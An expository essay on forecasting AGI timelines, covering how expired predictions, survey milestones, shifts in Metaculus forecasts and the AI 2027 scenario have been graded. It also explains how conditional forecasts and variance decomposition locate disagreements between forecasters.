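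The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from predictions whose dates have passed, forecasts of smaller milestones, changes in people's predicted AGI dates over time, and scenarios detailed enough to grade partway through.

### Predictions that have expired

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) cites Alan Turing's 1950 estimate that machines would pass his test of human-like conversation 30% of the time by 2000, and a 2011 prediction that AI would replace scientists and other thinking professions within a decade. The paper uses a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, which two researchers gathered for the Singularity Institute, a research group. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with human-level abilities. Armstrong converted each one to a single year by taking the midpoint of a range, the year with a 50% chance, or the median answer of a group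 of experts.

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. But 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting AI. They also found little support for the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

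The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column recording who was an expert. The 62 "expert" predictions were the ones labelled "expert authority" in a column about how people arrived at their dates. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and four others therefore appeared in both groups. The journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

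Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the predictor's field. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version with 65 predictions, gives a median of 2033 for AGI researchers since 2000 and 2051 for other AI researchers, though from only 13 and 16 people. Optimists may be more likely to choose to work on AGI, so the gap doesn't show which group knows more. Despite Armstrong's correction, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats the original finding that expert predictions are indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

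Because AGI hasn't arrived, all 15 expired predictions were necessarily too early, and any prediction that turns out to be too late must be for a date still in the future. The 15 failures also concern the same event, so they amount to far fewer than 15 independent mistakes.

Dates that people volunteer in public are also a biased sample. AI Impacts finds that surveys of similar people give dates roughly a decade later than these public predictions. The six pre-1980 predictions in its data all put AI less than 30 years away. Yet a 1970s survey of about ten times as many people suggests that most computer scientists did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right. Survey medians may therefore deserve more trust than famous predictions, but nobody can check most of them yet. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) counts 19 surveys since 1972, and every combined date in them falls after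 2030.

Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) reported that, in July 2023, Metaculus users' median date for "weakly general AI" was January 2026. That date has passed and the question is still open. This single miss is weak evidence of poor calibration, because half of a calibrated forecaster's median dates should pass before the event happens.

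Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, a date that is now close. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives this about a 6% chance. The post credits the company for making a prediction, but says that also predicting what would happen before then would have let outsiders check its view sooner.

### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

Forecasts of smaller milestones can be checked against many more outcomes. For AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Katja Grace, John Salvatier and colleagues asked machine learning researchers about 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Respondents gave the number of years until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to. The 352 respondents each answered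 a random selection of the questions.

Levermore (2023) scored the respondents' median answers six and a half years later. He judged that ten of the tasks had become feasible and estimated that the respondents had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been about 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner. So they were about right on the overall speed of progress.

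The respondents' score of 0.21 is no better than they would have gotten by giving every task a 31% chance, the share of tasks that turned out to be feasible. But nobody could have known that share in 2016, and Levermore's method rounded many probabilities down, which probably made the respondents look worse. He randomly shuffled the forecasts among the tasks once and got a worse score, 0.31, which suggests the respondents had some idea which tasks would come first.

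The results depend on who judges them. Levermore also posted his analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. A commenter there who was grading the same survey disagreed with him about speech transcription, and said that Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts would not have counted sorting long lists or writing Python code, because the survey specified how a neural network had to do them. Without those three tasks, the count would fall from ten to seven.

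In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared each median forecast with the year AI first did the task. By his count, the 2016 respondents were too early on six tasks and too late on six. AI Impacts put the same questions to about 740 researchers in summer 2022, nearly all of them new respondents. AI did nine tasks before the 2022 median date and none after it. It did eight of those nine before the date by which respondents had given it even a 10% chance.

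AI had arguably done three of the nine tasks before the survey began. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion, but the 2022 respondents expected AI to play that well in 2027. They predicted 2025 for grouping unfamiliar objects and for writing simple Python programs, both of which AI first did in 2021, according to Alexander. Perhaps they assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do, so they took the questions to mean something harder. That can't explain their forecasts for five other tasks. They expected those to take between four and ten years, but Alexander's judges ruled that ChatGPT could do them when it came out three months after the survey.

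### Why an early check makes forecasters look too slow

Alexander graded the 2022 survey in 2023 and found that AI had done nine tasks earlier than their median forecast dates and none later. This is weaker evidence of poor calibration than it seems, because the earliest median was 2024, so no task could have been late yet.

The same thing would happen to a perfect forecaster. Suppose she correctly gives each of 100 unrelated tasks a median of five years, with the same chance of success every year. After one year AI will have done about 13 of them, all before their medians. Anyone who grades only those 13 will conclude that she badly underestimates AI. No task can be late until after the fifth year, and the numbers of early and late tasks will be equal only when AI has done all 100.

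A fair check includes the unfinished tasks. The grader adds up the probabilities the forecaster gave for each task being done by the date of the check, then compares the total with the number of tasks done. Our perfect forecaster expected 13 tasks to be done, and 13 were. Levermore's comparison of nine expected with ten observed uses this method, so it is better evidence than a count of early and late dates.

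A rough version of this check still suggests that the 2022 respondents underestimated AI progress. If they gave each of the 29 tasks that AI had not already done at most a 10% chance of being done by early 2023, they expected AI to do at most about three by then, and it did six. But ChatGPT accounts for five of the six, so this is closer to one large surprise than to six separate ones.

The 2022 medians for 16 of the 32 tasks fall in 2027, so a fairer test will be possible in a little over a year. So many identical medians suggest that "five years" was a default for respondents who had no detailed view. The more distant dates are harder to check but seem less reliable. In 2016 respondents expected AI to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals by 2066, and in 2022 they expected it by 2037. If mathematicians accept OpenAI's claimed Navier–Stokes result, both dates would be far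 too late.

### Do the dates drift?

A forecaster's own changes of mind can reveal a problem long before AGI arrives. If her forecasts are coherent, she can't predict which way her probability will move. Suppose Ana gives AGI by 2035 a 50% chance, and a company plans to release a major model in the spring. She thinks there is a 40% chance that it will impress her, which would raise her forecast to 65%, and a 60% chance that it will disappoint her, which would lower it to 40%. Her expected forecast after the release is

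0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.50,

the same as today's. If she expected to be at 60% whatever the model was like, she should say 60% now. A long run of changes in one direction therefore suggests that a forecaster is responding too slowly to evidence.

This applies to the probability for a fixed date. Most forecasters publish medians instead, and a median should move later as time passes without AGI. Suppose Ben thinks every year that begins without AGI has the same chance of producing it, and gives even odds that it arrives within ten years. After a year without AGI, his median is still ten years away, which is a year later on the calendar. His probability for the original date has fallen from 50% to about 46%. Had AGI arrived during the year, which he gave a 7% chance, that probability would have risen to 100%. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is the 50% he started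 with.

"Platt's Law", named after the writer Charles Platt, is the observation that forecasters always put transformative AI about 30 years away. Alexander checked the AI Impacts surveys for a similar pattern and found that the median date for a typical task moved three years later between 2016 and 2022, half as much as it would have if respondents had kept it the same number of years away. He suspects that respondents were choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable, and the many five-year answers support him. But if the chance of success were the same every year, forecasters could also keep giving the same number of years without making a mistake.

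The median forecast for Metaculus' "weakly general AI" question has shifted repeatedly. In February 2025 it was October 2027, according to Metaculus. In July 2025, the question's page, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), showed 2 May 2027. Metaculus had the median at 23 June 2028 by June 2026 and at 23 August 2028 by late July, nearly 16 months later than the forecast from about a year before.

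It would be natural to conclude that users had become more sceptical, but they probably hadn't. In July 2025 they gave a 25% chance to weakly general AI by the end of that December and a 75% chance by May 2030. Removing the part of that distribution that had passed by July 2026 gives a new median of about spring 2029. The actual median was August 2028, so users expected the system several months sooner than their own earlier forecast implied. (This is rough. It assumes a steady chance between the published dates, and the people forecasting were not all the same.)

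By October 2026 the Metaculus forecast was 3 September 2027, almost a year earlier than its July forecast. The passage of time can't explain this shift, but OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra between the two forecasts may.

The forecast on this question has had much bigger swings. It started at about 2055 in 2020, and users brought it forward by about 20 years after OpenAI released GPT-3 that year. They then added back roughly 15 years for no clear reason, and cut even more in April 2022, when Google described its PaLM model. One user explained that the PaLM results were predictable but still removed uncertainty. That is a coherent reason to change the forecast, but it hardly justifies a change that large.

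### The AI Futures Project's changes of mind

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives a longer record for two individuals, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. These are their median dates for AGI:

| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | none |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
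| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, counting two changes in 2024 that the table leaves out. This looks like drift that a coherent forecaster should avoid, since by the fourth change he might have guessed the direction of the fifth. He had been discounting short timelines because he thought people interested in AI safety were biased towards them. In 2022 he admitted he had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Kokotajlo's median also moved only earlier between 2018 and 2022, although his colleague reconstructed the 2018 figure from a 30% chance by 2040.

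Still, several real surprises can come in a row. People who had such a run are also more likely to become known for short timelines and publish their history, so these two records aren't a fair sample.

In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts to later dates. Kokotajlo did so because of an argument, partly Lifland's, about the gap between high benchmark scores and real work. Lifland had found errors in their forecasting model, and experienced programmers in a METR trial had worked more slowly with AI tools. In 2026 both men moved towards earlier dates again. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, for instance, went from 2029 early in the year to mid-2028 by April.

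Several newspapers, including The Guardian, made the 2025 change look bigger than it was. They compared 2027, the year AI 2027 treated as roughly the most likely, with later forecasts that were medians or close to them. When many late dates are possible, the most likely single year usually comes before the median. For Ben, who gives AGI the same chance in every year that begins without it, the most likely year is always the next one, although his median is ten years away. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out, so it moved by about two and a half years over the following nine months.

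Other forecasters revised their dates at about the same times. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Peter Wildeford, a forecaster with an excellent record, moved their AGI dates later, while the writer Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Among well-known forecasters with several dated forecasts on record, all who changed their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. These comparisons are loose because people define AGI differently and sometimes change their own definitions between forecasts.

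One reversal is weak evidence of whether any of them is well calibrated. A good forecaster who received discouraging news in 2025 and encouraging news in 2026 would have reversed, and so would someone who follows the mood of the field. They were also reacting to many of the same models and METR results, so their reversals aren't independent tests of calibration.

The size of the changes can be more informative if forecasters publish probabilities for a fixed date. For a coherent forecaster who starts at probability p, the squared changes through the day the question resolves add up, on average, to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a starting probability of 50%. A fall from 50% to 35% and a return to 50% contributes only 0.045, so the forecaster would have to make that round trip more than five times before the movement looked excessive.

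### Grading AI 2027

Detailed scenarios can be easier to check than a bare date because they describe the years before AGI. Kokotajlo wrote one in 2021 called *What 2026 Looks Like*, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right. Among the exceptions, he expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. This record is impressive, but it may not be typical of such scenarios, because people rarely reread old ones that turned out badly.

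For the newer scenario, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculates the pace of progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario, so 50% means half as fast. For example, the scenario had a leading AI company reach a value of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so its valuation rose at about a third of the predicted pace. But its annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

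The headline result for 2025 was progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, but this figure depends on how the graders combined their results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and most of those measures grew roughly on schedule. To keep one subject from dominating, the graders first combined the predictions within each category, and got between 58% and 66%. Without this grouping, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

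That choice affects any forecast based on the pace. In AI 2027, AI takes over coding in early 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 32 months, until December 2027, and at 84% it would take 25 months, until May 2027.

The measured pace of progress can also depend on which forecast it is compared with. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace of a typical path from the project's model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve the project originally published, which contained an error.

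Revising a forecast's starting figure also makes progress harder to score. AI 2027 estimated how much AI speeds up research, and the project later decided that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high. As an invented example, suppose it had believed that AI made research 1.3 times as fast and predicted 1.6 a year later, then learned that the starting figure was really 1.1 and the current one is 1.35. Measured from the corrected starting figure, the gain is 0.25 out of a predicted 0.3, or 83% of the predicted pace. Measured from the original figure, it is only 0.05, or 17%. One of the graders, replying to criticism on the blog Second Thoughts, gives the revised starting figure as the main reason for the actual score of 17% on the research speed-up. AI Futures Project adds that it is still very unsure of the true speed-up.

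In August 2026 the project put the overall pace at 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75% for his own forecast. Some of the rise from 65% may come from a change in what the graders counted. They dropped the computing predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including one that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85%. The actual best score was 74.5%.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from autumn 2025, found progress only about a month behind the scenario over six months, or roughly 83% of the predicted pace. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), also by an outside grader, assesses a different scenario, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It marks three predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It also lists in advance the evidence that would change each verdict, which makes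 it harder to shift the standard later.

A pace also leaves out events that never happen. The project counts AI 2027's prediction that China would pool its AI projects by mid-2026 among its misses, but this miss can't be expressed as a percentage because China may never pool them. The scenario also put the leading company three to nine months ahead, while the project now thinks the best American companies are at most about two months apart.

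A pace doesn't measure how well calibrated the forecasters were, because a scenario is one path without probabilities. Both Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AGI later than it arrives in the scenario, so they should have predicted a pace below 100%. Lifland's median at publication was 2031, which would have meant a pace of under 50% if progress had slowed evenly from the start. The measured pace was faster, yet he moved his date four years later during 2025. This is consistent if he expects revenue, computing power and benchmark scores to stay close to the scenario while the last steps to AGI, which nobody can grade yet, take much longer.

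## What do forecasters with different AGI timelines disagree about?

Two forecasters whose AGI dates are 20 years apart may define AGI differently. They may also expect different events in the next few years, or expect much the same events and disagree about what those events will lead to. Their dates don't show which. Near-term scores don't help much either, since AI Digest's respondents with early and late dates forecast the 2025 benchmarks about equally well. Conditional forecasts, in which each player says how likely AGI is if some nearer event happens and how likely if it doesn't, can locate the disagreement.

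### Taking a gap apart

Suppose Ana gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance and Ben gives it 15%. They should first check that they are using the same definition. If Ben was picturing machines that also do all physical work, he might go up to 25% after reading Ana's definition, and ten of the 45 points between them would have come from their different definitions. Suppose instead that they check and Ben stays at 15%.

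They then choose a milestone that will resolve soon, such as whether an AI system will complete a month-long research project as well as a skilled researcher by the end of 2028. These are their answers:

| Question | Ana | Ben | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the milestone happen? | 70% | 30% | 40 |
| AGI by 2035, if it happens | 75% | 22% | 53 |
| AGI by 2035, if it doesn't | 25% | 12% | 13 |
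| AGI by 2035, overall | 60% | 15% | 45 |

Each player's overall forecast is the average of the two conditional ones, weighted by the chance that the player gives the milestone:

Ana: 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.60

Ben: 0.30 × 0.22 + 0.70 × 0.12 = 0.15

The players' 40-point disagreement about the milestone explains less than half of their 45-point disagreement about AGI. If Ben accepted Ana's 70% for the milestone and kept his conditional forecasts, his AGI forecast would rise by 4 points, to 19%. If Ana accepted Ben's 30% and kept hers, her AGI forecast would fall by 20 points, to 40%. The rest of the disagreement comes from what each of them would believe about AGI after learning whether the milestone was reached.

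If the milestone happens, Ana's Brier score on it will be 0.09 and Ben's 0.49, so she will have forecast it much better. Yet they will be further apart on AGI than before. If the milestone doesn't happen, the gap will shrink to 13 points, because Ana will lower her AGI probability by 35 points and Ben will lower his by only 3. So a question can show who understood the next few years better without settling the disagreement about AGI. Going by their own probabilities for the milestone, Ana expects the gap to average 41 points once the question resolves, while Ben expects 25 because he thinks she will be the one to change her mind.

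Ben would take a success nearly as seriously as Ana would, even though his probability would rise only a little. The milestone would double her odds on AGI, from 1.5:1 to 3:1, and multiply his by 1.6. The same evidence moves someone who starts at 15% by fewer points than someone who starts at 60%.

### Which questions are worth asking

The best question for a forecaster is one whose answer she expects to change her forecast. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) calls this the question's value of information, which depends on how much each possible answer would change her forecast and how likely she thinks each answer is.

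There are several ways to calculate it. Let u be the forecaster's current probability of AGI and c the chance she gives the milestone. Let u₁ be her probability of AGI if the milestone happens and u₀ her probability if it doesn't. A simple measure, which goes with the Brier score, is the average squared change in her forecast:

c(u₁ − u)² + (1 − c)(u₀ − u)².

A question's value is at most u(1 − u), the value of learning the answer about AGI itself. Dividing its value by that maximum gives the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that she expects the question to remove. Ana expects the research milestone to remove 22% of her uncertainty, but Ben expects it to remove only 1.6% of his. The milestone is therefore a crux (a question whose answer would substantially change a forecaster's view) for Ana but not for Ben.

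Dramatic events often rank low on this measure. If Ana thought a breakthrough would raise her forecast from 60% to 99%, but gave it only a 1% chance, learning whether it happened would remove, on average, only about 0.6% of her uncertainty. She would do better to ask about a less dramatic event that could go either way.

Ben also needs to name the events that would change his own mind, because Ana's milestone mostly tests Ana's view. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that forecasters try another person's breakdown of the problem with their own probabilities. If Ben tried this with Ana's breakdown, he might find a step he had overlooked, or a single step that accounts for most of the gap between their forecasts.

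### The conditional trees study

The Forecasting Research Institute spent May 2022 to October 2023 testing a way to find such questions. It tested the method on the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the human population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. The study therefore provides little direct evidence about AGI dates, but the same method would work for them.

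McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the probability of extinction, then named earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that estimate. These events form a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event changes the probability of later ones. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight skilled forecasters, seven of them officially superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was and how each answer would change their estimate of the probability of extinction.

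The researchers compared 13 of the new questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 beat all ten popular ones. The table gives the average share of the forecasters' uncertainty that each question would remove, for the top five in each set:

| Question | Source | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual (by 2050) | Interviews | 6.34% |
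| AI systems take away many people's rights or assets (by 2030) | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning (by 2030) | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers must disable a costly AI that seeks power (by 2050) | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible (by 2030) | Interviews | 1.37% |
| Success at aligning superhuman AI | Platforms | 0.28% |
| AI passes the Turing test in a well-known long-term bet | Platforms | 0.27% |
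| Brain emulation | Platforms | 0.23% |
| Machines match human intelligence | Platforms | 0.14% |
| Restrictions on computing power | Platforms | 0.13% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among those that resolve between 2050 and 2070, the new ones were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

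Learning whether machines had matched human intelligence would have told forecasters who were relatively sceptical about the danger almost nothing about whether AI would kill everyone. Such a forecaster could move her AGI date from 2060 to 2030 and hardly change her view of the risk. Someone worried about AI might expect the earlier date to alarm her and be puzzled when it didn't.

The top question, about large-scale deaths, is informative about extinction partly because such deaths are so close to it, but by then a warning is of limited use. The question about rights and assets resolves earlier and is fairly concrete. It would resolve "yes" if, for example, AI systems prevented at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Revenue is a more ordinary measure that anyone can follow each quarter.

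All these values also come from forecasters predicting how they will react. They spent at most a minute on each snap forecast, and people may not change their minds as they expect to. The institute hopes to check this when questions begin to resolve in 2030. The experts tended to value different questions than the superforecasters did, especially ones about whether developers had managed to align AI with human intentions. But 13 of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction above 10%, so the difference could come from their worry rather than their expertise.

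Anyone can forecast four of the best questions in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series that runs until 2100. Each comes with a conditional pair, in which forecasters give the chance of extinction if the event happens and if it doesn't. Only one half of such a pair can ever be tested. If Ana's research milestone happens, nobody will find out whether she was right to give a 25% chance of extinction without it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also put conditional questions to 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI.

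### Erdil and Barnett on agency and growth

In March 2025 Epoch AI released a podcast in which two of its researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, tried to work out why their timelines differed. To avoid arguing over what AGI means, they asked when US economic growth would exceed 5% a year. Barnett's median estimate was 10 to 15 years away, and Erdil's was 30 to 35.

Erdil and Barnett had much the same evidence. The models of the time could solve very hard mathematics problems and write complex programs, but they got stuck in loops when using a web browser for routine tasks. Erdil and Barnett disagreed about how long it would take to fix the models' lack of what they called agency, the ability to pursue a goal through many steps, notice when a plan is failing and change it.

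Erdil thought that agency was a much harder problem than mathematics. He cited short puzzles by Colin Fraser. In one, a model searches 16 files for a password and is told that if any file is empty, all the lower-numbered files are empty too. The password must be in the last file, but models opened files at random. In another, the password is in one of ten files, finding it pays $3, and opening each file costs $1. Finding it would cost $5.50 on average, so the sensible choice is not to play, but the models played anyway. These puzzles need almost no knowledge and very little reading, so it is hard to blame the failures on a lack of information.

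He also argued from evolution that everyday abilities may be far more complicated than they feel. Chess players differ enormously in skill, but nearly everyone can walk, handle objects and run errands, and natural selection worked on these abilities for a very long time. This is a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. If it holds for agency, progress in mathematics is weak evidence about when AI will be able to do an ordinary office job.

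Erdil also argued that developers had increased computing power by nine orders of magnitude in a decade, and that perhaps three more were possible by 2030. That might be enough to solve one more big problem, but the problem might be something like handling very long documents instead of agency. Each time AI had overcome one obstacle, researchers had found others they hadn't noticed.

Barnett drew the opposite lesson from the same history. Games, language and mathematics had each looked hard until developers found an approach that improved with scale, and then progress was fast. He thought only one or two obstacles of that size might remain. Developers had barely begun to train models on long tasks by trial and error, and they could increase that training enormously. It had been a surprise that models trained to predict text could hold a conversation at all, so he thought further training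 could probably fix their silly mistakes within a few years, though he wasn't sure.

He also asked why Erdil, who had repeatedly moved his dates earlier, didn't move them all the way to Barnett's. Erdil replied that some things had gone faster than he expected, especially mathematics and revenue, but that agency hadn't. Repeated changes in one direction can be a warning sign, but to be coherent, Erdil only has to move his dates to where he expects them to end up, which could still be decades later than Barnett's.

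Barnett and Erdil agreed more about how AI would affect the economy. Both expected most of the growth to come from automating huge amounts of routine work, rather than from a small number of brilliant AI scientists. Barnett also doubted that human-level AI would guarantee explosive economic growth, and gave a 70% to 80% chance that it would lead to growth of 30% a year. Much of the gap between their dates therefore came from how soon they expected AI to become a competent worker, although Erdil also expected more delay in putting it to use.

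Events since then have favoured Barnett on at least one point. Erdil had complained that agency had no trend line. METR's time horizon, first published that same month, is the closest to one, and the longest 50% horizon reached at least 16 hours by May 2026. A model can't complete a 16-hour programming task without following a plan and correcting mistakes. But METR's tasks have clear goals and mostly involve software, so Erdil could reasonably say they still leave out much of what he meant by agency. A better test would use messy office work, and both men would agree beforehand on what result would change their minds.

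### Lifland and Erdil on what a benchmark means

Erdil and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagree less about how well AI will score on benchmarks than about how much a high score would matter. In spring 2025, Lifland's median date for AGI was 2031, while Erdil's median for AI that can do any remote job was about 2055.

Lifland and Erdil had both underestimated progress on similar benchmarks, but Lifland changed his forecast far more. Since 2021, he had moved his median date 29 years earlier. Erdil had expected top-level results in school mathematics contests to take about twice as long as they did, but he moved his date only from about 2064 to about 2055. Their definitions differ, and Lifland also had other reasons for moving his date.

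To Lifland, a high benchmark score means that AI has covered a known part of the distance to AGI, and developers can close the remaining gaps in a matter of years. In the forecast published with AI 2027, he and his colleagues first estimated when models would master RE-Bench, the set of machine learning engineering problems that AI Digest also used. They then added time for the parts of real research that RE-Bench leaves out.

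Erdil could accept every benchmark score that Lifland forecasts without changing his own AGI date. He agrees that AI is improving quickly at programming, but thinks that the skills these benchmarks leave out are of a different kind, and that progress on the benchmarks hasn't carried over to them. When AI overtook the experts' reference solutions on RE-Bench in 2025, Lifland could count it as progress towards automated research, while for Erdil it was another gain in an area where he already expected them.

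Lifland and Erdil would therefore learn little about AGI from a bet on next year's RE-Bench score. They need a question they would answer differently because of their views about transfer. They could ask whether a model that masters a programming benchmark will also be able to do an office job that nobody trained it for.

### A threefold acceleration

In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey, conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute, that measured how much hypothetical test results would change people's forecasts. The participants were ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI forecasting or technical AI research.

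The main question was whether AI progress would at least triple in speed before 2029. METR measured progress by "effective compute", which combines extra computing power with better methods. For example, if a developer uses twice the computing power, and a new method needs only half as much power for the same result, effective compute grows fourfold. The question resolves "yes" if effective compute grows by as large a factor in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018.

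| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

When forecasters assume that AI can complete the month-long projects, the gap between the two groups shrinks from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters change their forecasts. Ana and Ben's forecasts moved apart when their milestone happened, but these two groups seem to disagree mainly about whether AI will become good enough at research to complete such projects. They mostly agree about how likely it would then be to speed up AI development.

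Both groups would hardly have changed their forecasts if AI had scored above human level on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, because many participants already expected this by 2027. One participant also doubted that the benchmark captured novelty or open-ended planning, which is similar to Erdil's complaint. If a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert participants would have thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would have remained much more sceptical.

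METR and the institute also asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use in a single year. The experts' medians were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Even a tenfold acceleration did not close that gap. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, which can widen the gap in percentage points. For example, doubling estimates of 18% and 0.5% would widen the gap from 17.5 points to 35.

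Part of this disagreement may have been about whether a threefold acceleration implies AGI. The experts generally thought it did, while the superforecasters were split. The superforecasters also doubted that even AGI could change energy use so quickly, because of physical limits and because people would intervene. METR could separate these reasons by asking about energy use in a world that definitely has AGI, with the definition written out.

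There were so few participants that one or two different answers could have moved either median a good deal, and on several questions individual answers differed by a factor of a thousand or more. The convergence on month-long projects is promising and worth testing on a larger panel, but it is too uncertain to treat as an established fact about experts and superforecasters.

### How much of the spread is disagreement?

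Analysts use a standard result in statistics to separate disagreement within a panel from each member's own uncertainty. The variance of the pooled forecasts equals the average of the members' own variances plus the variance of their expected values. Suppose Ana expects economic growth of 2% and Ben expects 4%, each with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The average of their own variances is 1. Their expected values are each one point from the mean of 3%, so the variance between them is also 1, and disagreement accounts for half of the total.

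Murphy and colleagues found a similarly even split among LEAP's experts, who did not divide by profession. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar medians, and the differences between them were rarely statistically significant. But a quarter of all the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to earn most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

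AI researchers also disagree about the distant future. In Adamczewski's analysis of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the middle half of the experts put the chance of full automation within 80 years, by 2103, at between 25% and 100%.

These figures don't show whether people disagree about AI itself or about its effects. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people debating AI and the economy mostly disagree about AI itself. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast economic measures overall and in each scenario.

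The researchers could therefore divide the variance in four. For the economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, it came out like this:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

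Disagreement makes up only about 16% of the total variance, and nearly all of it is about how AI would affect growth. That share is much smaller than in LEAP, probably because the long historical record of growth keeps most forecasts close to 2% or 3%, while few of LEAP's questions have such an obvious starting point. People disagree more about more unusual outcomes. For the share of Americans in the labour force in 2050, disagreement about effects within a scenario rises to 40% of the variance among economists and 62% among AI experts.

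The scenarios bundle many abilities together, from running a company to doing housework with robots, so two economists who both considered "rapid progress" may have pictured different machines. The analysis would then count their disagreement about AI as one about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but think the effect was small because, judging by the written explanations, most people understood the scenarios in similar ways.

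On average, the economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, almost the same as the AI experts' 62%. But the median economist forecast economic growth of 2.5% in 2030 overall, and only 3.3% if AI progress is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, gives their reasons: electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, power stations and data centres take years to build, and an ageing population will slow growth whatever AI can do.

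Ranking people simply as optimists or pessimists about AI is misleading, because someone can think rapid progress is less likely and still expect it to have larger effects. When LEAP's panelists answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, the median computer scientist gave rapid progress a 15% chance, compared with the economists' 20%. But if rapid progress did come, the computer scientists expected growth of 5% in 2030, and the economists expected 3%.

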